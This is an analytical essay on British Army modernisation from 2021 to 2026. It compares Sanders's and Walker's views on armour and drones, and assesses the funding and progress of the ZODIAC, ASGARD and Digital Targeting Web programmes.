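It is also possible that Sanders always thought both were needed. In March 2021 he called ships, armour and aircraft critical to Britain's alliances. The Financial Times' *Defence secretary calls for greater share of UK spending on military* (2023) reported that in June 2023 he asked for forces "balanced across all of the domains", and that September he still wanted a "software defined" army. This explanation best fits his statements on technology. But someone who wants both could support almost any budget, so it does not explain why he stopped dismissing troop numbers and started defending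 them.

Sanders changed his view of what the Army could do without a good deal, but his view of data and AI only a little. The invasion and his appointment came less than four months apart, so it is unclear from the timing how much the war influenced him and how much the job did.

### Drones and armour in 2025 and 2026

The war has changed since Sanders urged caution. David Petraeus, a retired US general and former CIA director, discussed it in September 2026 in *Episode 128*, a RUSI podcast. According to RUSI's summary, uncrewed systems account for nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded on the front line, and traditional armoured manoeuvre has "effectively stopped". Petraeus told the House of Lords the same month that tanks and artillery operate only under "extraordinary threat", UK Defence Journal reported.

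President Volodymyr Zelenskyy gave an even higher figure for March 2026. He attributed about 34,000 serious Russian casualties, or 96% of the total, to drones and 1,363 to artillery and everything else (Euromaidan Press, *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*, 2026). Ukraine has an interest in these numbers, and it may count drone casualties more completely because drones film their own strikes. Still, artillery caused about 80% of casualties early in the war, and no plausible counting error would explain such a large reversal.

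The movement of the front supports Petraeus's point about manoeuvre. Russian forces took 21 months to advance 39 km from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk, or about 60 metres a day, and committed at least 170,000 troops to the effort, according to *Russian partial battlefield air interdiction enabled recent Russian advances in Pokrovsk* from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group. Progress then slowed further. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 8, 2026* puts Russia's net gains, including infiltrations, at 361 square kilometres in the six months to September 2026, against 2,485 in six months of 2025.

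Russia has tried better-protected armour. In July 2026, Trench Art's *The Russians Spent Months Planning A Powerful Tank Attack* described an assault with tanks that could shoot down incoming drones. Ukrainian drones defeated the assault, partly because the tanks carried too few interceptors. Petraeus told Hauschild that defences can stop 90% of drones. If each drone has an independent 10% chance of getting through, a tank that faces ten drones has a 65% chance of being hit at least once, and a tank that faces 20 has an 88% chance.

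Defenders of armour can answer that soldiers on foot are also dying in huge numbers. Most Russian attacks now use small groups of infantry, and Russian losses per square kilometre gained rose from 85 in 2025 to 290 in 2026, according to Radio Svoboda estimates in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. Drones have made every method of attack difficult, so taking soldiers out of vehicles does not solve the problem, and it exposes them to shell fragments and bullets. Retired Colonel de Bretton-Gordon argued in *The tank is not dead* in October 2026 that the Army's new Challenger 3 tank remains potent if commanders use it intelligently.

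Walker made the fullest official case for armour in his speech to the armoured vehicle conference. He expects most soldiers to drive to battle and fight from their vehicles, against an enemy that also has an extraordinary number of armoured vehicles. This is a strong argument for protected transport but a weaker one for massed tank attacks, because Walker did not show how the vehicles would cross ground that drones watch as closely as they do in Ukraine.

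Walker's plans are consistent with much of Petraeus's point. He wants crewed tanks, armoured vehicles and attack helicopters to provide only 20% of the Army's ability to kill. Another 40% would come from uncrewed vehicles, vessels and aircraft that the Army is prepared to lose, and the last 40% from cheap one-way weapons. Sanders refused to sell the Army's armour and warned against giving it up for this kind of weapon. Walker has kept the armour, but he expects one-way weapons to provide twice as much killing power.

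## How much of the digital Army was built?

By late 2026 the Army had tried AI targeting software in large exercises, put some of it into use with troops in Estonia and bought thousands of small drones. It had not connected the whole force and expected to do much of that work between 2030 and 2035.

### The programme Sanders inherited

Future Soldier, which the Army launched in November 2021, was a plan for a smaller force with newer equipment. The target for regular soldiers fell from 82,000 to 72,500, and the Army intended to replace 35 of its 38 main types of equipment.

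Sanders kept most of the equipment plan but changed what the force was preparing for. After announcing Operation Mobilise, he reorganised the Army around NATO's needs. The British Army's *Army chief sets out plan for next generation of war fighters* describes a 3rd Division strengthened to fight under NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, and a 1st Division headquarters that could also command a battle. Sanders said the Field Army had worked out how it would fight in 2026 with the equipment it already had.

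The government now plans to reverse just over a third of the cut in soldiers. The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) includes a regular Army of 76,000, but not until the 2030s. The House of Lords Library notes that personnel figures across the armed forces have recently improved, but the long-term trend in trained strength is still downward.

New vehicles have arrived slowly. In September 2023 Sanders said soldiers were "blown away" by Ajax, an armoured vehicle that shows data from optical, thermal and acoustic sensors on one display. According to the British Army, his successor, General Sir Roly Walker, told an armoured vehicle conference in early 2026 that Ajax was under investigation after events on an exercise. Problems with Ajax matter to the digital plan because it was meant to be one of the Army's main sensors. Walker also acknowledged delays to the Boxer armoured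 vehicle and expected the first 18 Challenger 3 tanks in 2027.

### What the Land Operating Concept decides

The Land Operating Concept of 2023 sets out how the Army expects to fight, but it is not an order for equipment. It gives planners a shared picture of a future battle for judging proposed units and purchases. For instance, if the picture includes an enemy who can quickly find a large headquarters, planners have a reason to pay for small ones that move often.

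The British Army's October 2023 AI plan quotes the concept's forecast that AI will "transform the tempo of kill-chains". The concept also warns that AI will give enemies another way to attack. The Army's aim to become a "software defined force" instead of one organised around its vehicles comes from the same concept.

Sanders told the arms fair that the Army had tested the concept through 55 days of wargaming and wide peer review, but he did not say what happened in the games. In a war game, players command opposing forces, and umpires or software decide the results. This is a good way to find a plan that fails against a clever opponent, but a poor way to prove that a technology works, because the designers have to assume how well the sensors, networks and weapons will perform. If they assume that data arrives within seconds, the connected force will probably do well.

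### The promises of September 2023

Sanders's speech to the DSEI arms fair that month contained his most specific digital promises as head of the Army:

- Data was the Army's "second most valuable asset behind our people". This was already policy, since a 2021 data strategy from the Ministry of Defence had set the same goal for all the forces by 2025. In practice it means making someone responsible for each set of data and labelling it consistently enough for software to use.
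- The Army AI Centre already existed, as a team inside Army headquarters.
- The Army had more than 25 AI projects under way, with more starting each week. Sanders did not say what they cost or how many soldiers used them.
- The Army would spend £1.3 billion on vehicle-mounted electronic warfare, signals intelligence (listening to enemy transmissions) and cyber equipment, and double the workforce in these fields.
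- A new drone group would form by the end of the year inside Joint Aviation Command. This was a change of organisation, intended to give companies one place to bring their designs.
- A new contract for Project ZODIAC would cut the sensor-to-effector loop to "previously unimaginable timelines".

The Army also gave itself until 1 April 2024 to become "AI ready". Its October plan defined this as having better data, access to the technology, processes for using it safely and staff with basic AI knowledge. But the Army had not yet created the framework for measuring progress, so there was no clear test for meeting the deadline. The plan also warned that many commercial AI projects fail when companies try to expand them beyond a pilot.

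### ZODIAC is still a prototype

According to Janes, ZODIAC is meant to tell sensors where to look, collect and combine what they report, and send the result to the people who need it. The Army needed such a system. In an August 2021 notice, the Ministry of Defence (2021) said that the Army's surveillance systems could not use national intelligence, and that poor connections limited what the Army could share in return. The ministry hoped that projects at Strategic Command, which Sanders then led, would fill some other gaps, but it noted "serious concerns" about their funding.

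Roke (2023), the technology company that won the contract Sanders praised, said it was worth £40 million over two years. Army Technology reported that Roke delivered a prototype to the 3rd Division in June 2024 and that the company said it had done so on time and within budget. In August 2025 the Ministry of Defence (2025) announced further research to make the prototype "suitable to scale" and to reduce the risk in any purchase "that may take place".

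The next step is a much larger contract. The Ministry of Defence's *ZODIAC Managing Agent (MA)* (2026) values it at £212 million before tax and lists its likely dates as July 2027 to July 2034. In August 2026 the defence company QinetiQ, which said it had already supported ZODIAC for seven years, was still assembling a team to compete for work on expanding the system. If the ministry keeps to its dates, the contract meant to take ZODIAC beyond a prototype will start almost four years after Sanders's speech.

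Roke appears to have delivered what its contract required. The promise about timelines is harder to defend, because most of the Army cannot use a prototype, even if it can show that a faster decision loop is possible.

### Was the money there?

Sanders told the arms fair that the equipment plan gave the Army £41 billion over ten years and that its renewal needed no new money. Four months later he said that only 18% of a £44 billion plan (about £8 billion) had confirmed funding, as Galer (2024) reported in *British Army only has confirmed funding for 18% of equipment plan*.

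A ministry spokesperson gave Galer slightly different figures, saying that £9.3 billion of £42.4 billion, or 22%, was "committed". The spokesperson said the ministry deliberately leaves much of a ten-year plan uncommitted, and that the average committed share is 25%. Committed money is normally tied to a contract or another firm obligation, while ministers can still move or cut the rest of the budget. No army would sign contracts in 2024 for everything it hopes to buy by 2033, so a low percentage does not prove the Army was short of money.

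The two statements are compatible, because in September Sanders described the size of the budget and in January he described how much of it was safe. But his message to industry had changed. He had called the plan "tested and robust", and now suggested that the unconfirmed funding was at risk.

In between, on 4 December 2023, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, reported on the equipment plan for all the armed forces. Shephard Media's *UK watchdog reveals $22 billion hole in military equipment plan* gives the estimated cost as £305.5 billion against a budget of £288.6 billion. The plan was £16.9 billion over budget, after being £2.6 billion under budget a year earlier. These totals do not show how much the Army stood to lose, but the shortfall made its uncommitted projects easier targets for cuts. Sanders's claim that renewal needed no new money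 depended on the ministry being able to afford its existing plans.

Parliament then had trouble tracking the spending. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, said the ministry had refused to publish an Equipment Plan since November 2022. By June 2026 the committee was warning that the lack of a credible plan was raising costs, according to Public Finance's *Military spending plan delays undermine credibility with allies, PAC warns* (2026).

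### ASGARD and the promise to double fighting power

Soon after he succeeded Sanders in June 2024, Walker promised to double the Army's fighting power by 2027 and triple it by 2030. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review then set a goal of a tenfold increase by 2035. In *Land Power and the Foundation of Deterrence*, Walker (2026) repeated these goals but did not say how the Army measures fighting power. The measure could be the number of targets destroyed in a day, the range of the Army's weapons or the odds of winning a battle, and each would give a very different result.

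Project ASGARD is his main way of reaching the targets. It connects drones and other sensors to AI software and weapons so that soldiers can find and strike an enemy faster and at longer range. The Army used parts of it in Estonia in May 2025. A year later, staff ran a corps headquarters, which commands several divisions, from beneath Trafalgar Square in London. They ran it for three weeks and linked it to troops exercising in Estonia.

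Walker said that a corps planning cycle that once took 72 hours could now take one, and that a corps that used to attack 24 targets a day could attack ten times as many. Sanders never gave figures like these. But Walker did not explain how the Army measured them or how often the software made mistakes. The London headquarters was also part of a command-post exercise, which tests the staff and their systems more than the force's ability to hit real targets.

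Ten times as many targets means 240 a day, or one every six minutes. Walker described a headquarters in which people "increasingly get to say yes or no", so the Army would need enough people to check targets at that rate. He also said the number of strikes was now limited only by munitions. Striking 240 targets a day would take 7,200 weapons a month at one per target, and many targets need more than one. This supports Sanders's 2022 warning about small stockpiles.

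The Army has kept adding to the system. West (2026), in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*, reported in November that a ground robot had sent targets to ASGARD during an exercise in Kenya. ARX Robotics, the robot's maker, claims this made the process ten times faster.

The Ministry of Defence says troops in Estonia already use the ASGARD approach. It invested £100 million over the previous two years and plans to invest £370 million over the four years to 2030. Between 2030 and 2035, it plans to extend the network to all the Army's crewed and uncrewed systems and introduce the new radios this requires. Walker has started on the radios, and £100 million worth were delivered in the first half of 2026.

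Drones have reached soldiers faster than the network has. Walker said in mid-2026 that the Army had given soldiers 10,000 small drones, about one for every seven regulars. It had also received 50 electronic warfare systems and enough counter-drone equipment for a brigade. No auditor has publicly confirmed these totals, though deliveries are easier to verify than a rise in fighting power.

### The Digital Targeting Web

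ASGARD is an Army system, while the Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services. That makes the web the closest successor to the multi-domain integration Sanders wanted in 2021. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* promised more than £1 billion for the web. The 2026 plan gives it £1.8 billion over four years.

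*Additional GBP1.8 billion allocated for digital targeting web* (Rozouvan, 2026) treats the later sum as extra money, but the plan presents £1.8 billion as the web's spending for the whole period, so the two figures probably overlap. Another £5.5 billion goes to the "digital backbone", the networks and computing that the web needs. The web's £1.8 billion also covers a cloud for secret data, and the ministry promised a basic version for later in 2026. Sanders had called for a single cloud in July 2020.

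The government promised a first working version of the web in 2026 and delivery in 2027, but the investment plan puts full capability in the 2030s. Noah Sylvia's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by RUSI in November 2026, is the most useful independent assessment. Sylvia found strong foundations and significant technical progress, but also gaps in putting the idea into practice. He recommended that the ministry publish its technical standards, fix shortages of digital skills and test the connections in realistically sized exercises.

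Sylvia also wanted the web's leaders to have more authority, so that they could align budgets and organisations across defence. Strategic Command lacked that authority under Sanders and had to rely on influence, because each service chose its own equipment. Even with better software, someone still needs the power to make the Navy, Army and RAF buy systems that connect.

By late 2026 the main projects stood as follows:

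| Project | Money | Trials | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZODIAC | £40m contract in 2023; £212m contract planned from 2027 | With the 3rd Division and on Army exercises | Prototype only |
| ASGARD | £100m over two years; £370m planned to 2030 | Estonia, London and Kenya | With troops in Estonia; whole Army planned for 2030–35 |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8bn planned to 2030 | With ASGARD in May 2026 | Early parts; full capability planned for 2030–35 |
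| Small drones | Part of £300m spent on drones and other expendable systems in six months | In regular training | 10,000 delivered, according to Walker |

### What the 2026 plan pays for

The ministry published the Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026, a year after the review it was meant to implement. The plan covers £298 billion of spending over four years, including £1.6 billion of new investment in Army drones and ASGARD, compared with £4.4 billion for Challenger 3, Ajax and Boxer armoured vehicles. These sums show that the Army is adding a digital force to its armoured one, which is closer to what Sanders wanted after the invasion of Ukraine than to what he said in his 2021 speeches. The difference in spending is not evidence of which the Army values more, because software costs much less than tanks.

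Spending on AI is harder to measure. The plan's four specific AI programmes total £300 million, including £80 million for software to help Army commanders make decisions. The ministry says much more AI spending is part of larger projects. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) puts the total for military AI systems at more than £5 billion. The difference depends mostly on how much of a drone or targeting network someone counts as AI.

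The ministry plans to spend the largest sums, at least £17 billion in total, on the backbone and the targeting web between 2030 and 2035. That would raise annual spending from about £1.8 billion to around £3 billion. The money will have to come from a future spending review, and Drone Wars UK noted that by September 2026 Britain already had a new prime minister and a new defence secretary.

In November the National Audit Office's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* (2026) concluded that the plan provides a foundation for carrying out the defence review and that the process had improved cost estimates, but that the ministry had not resolved how to deal with emerging cost pressures. Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn* (2026) reported the auditors' warning of a "bow wave" of spending pressure, which is a serious risk for a network that the Army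 intends to extend after 2030. The NAO did not question the ministry's choice of equipment, so its report is evidence about affordability, not about whether ASGARD works.

### Sanders's interest in the outcome

Sanders now has a commercial connection to part of this spending. He advises STARK, which makes attack drones, and Walker wants cheap one-way weapons to provide 40% of the Army's killing power. The investment plan includes £400 million for inexpensive, expendable systems and weapons, and STARK could compete for that work.

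Sanders also sits in the House of Lords, where he can comment on the Army's progress. If he speaks there about buying drones while he works for STARK, the rules of the House require him to declare that interest.
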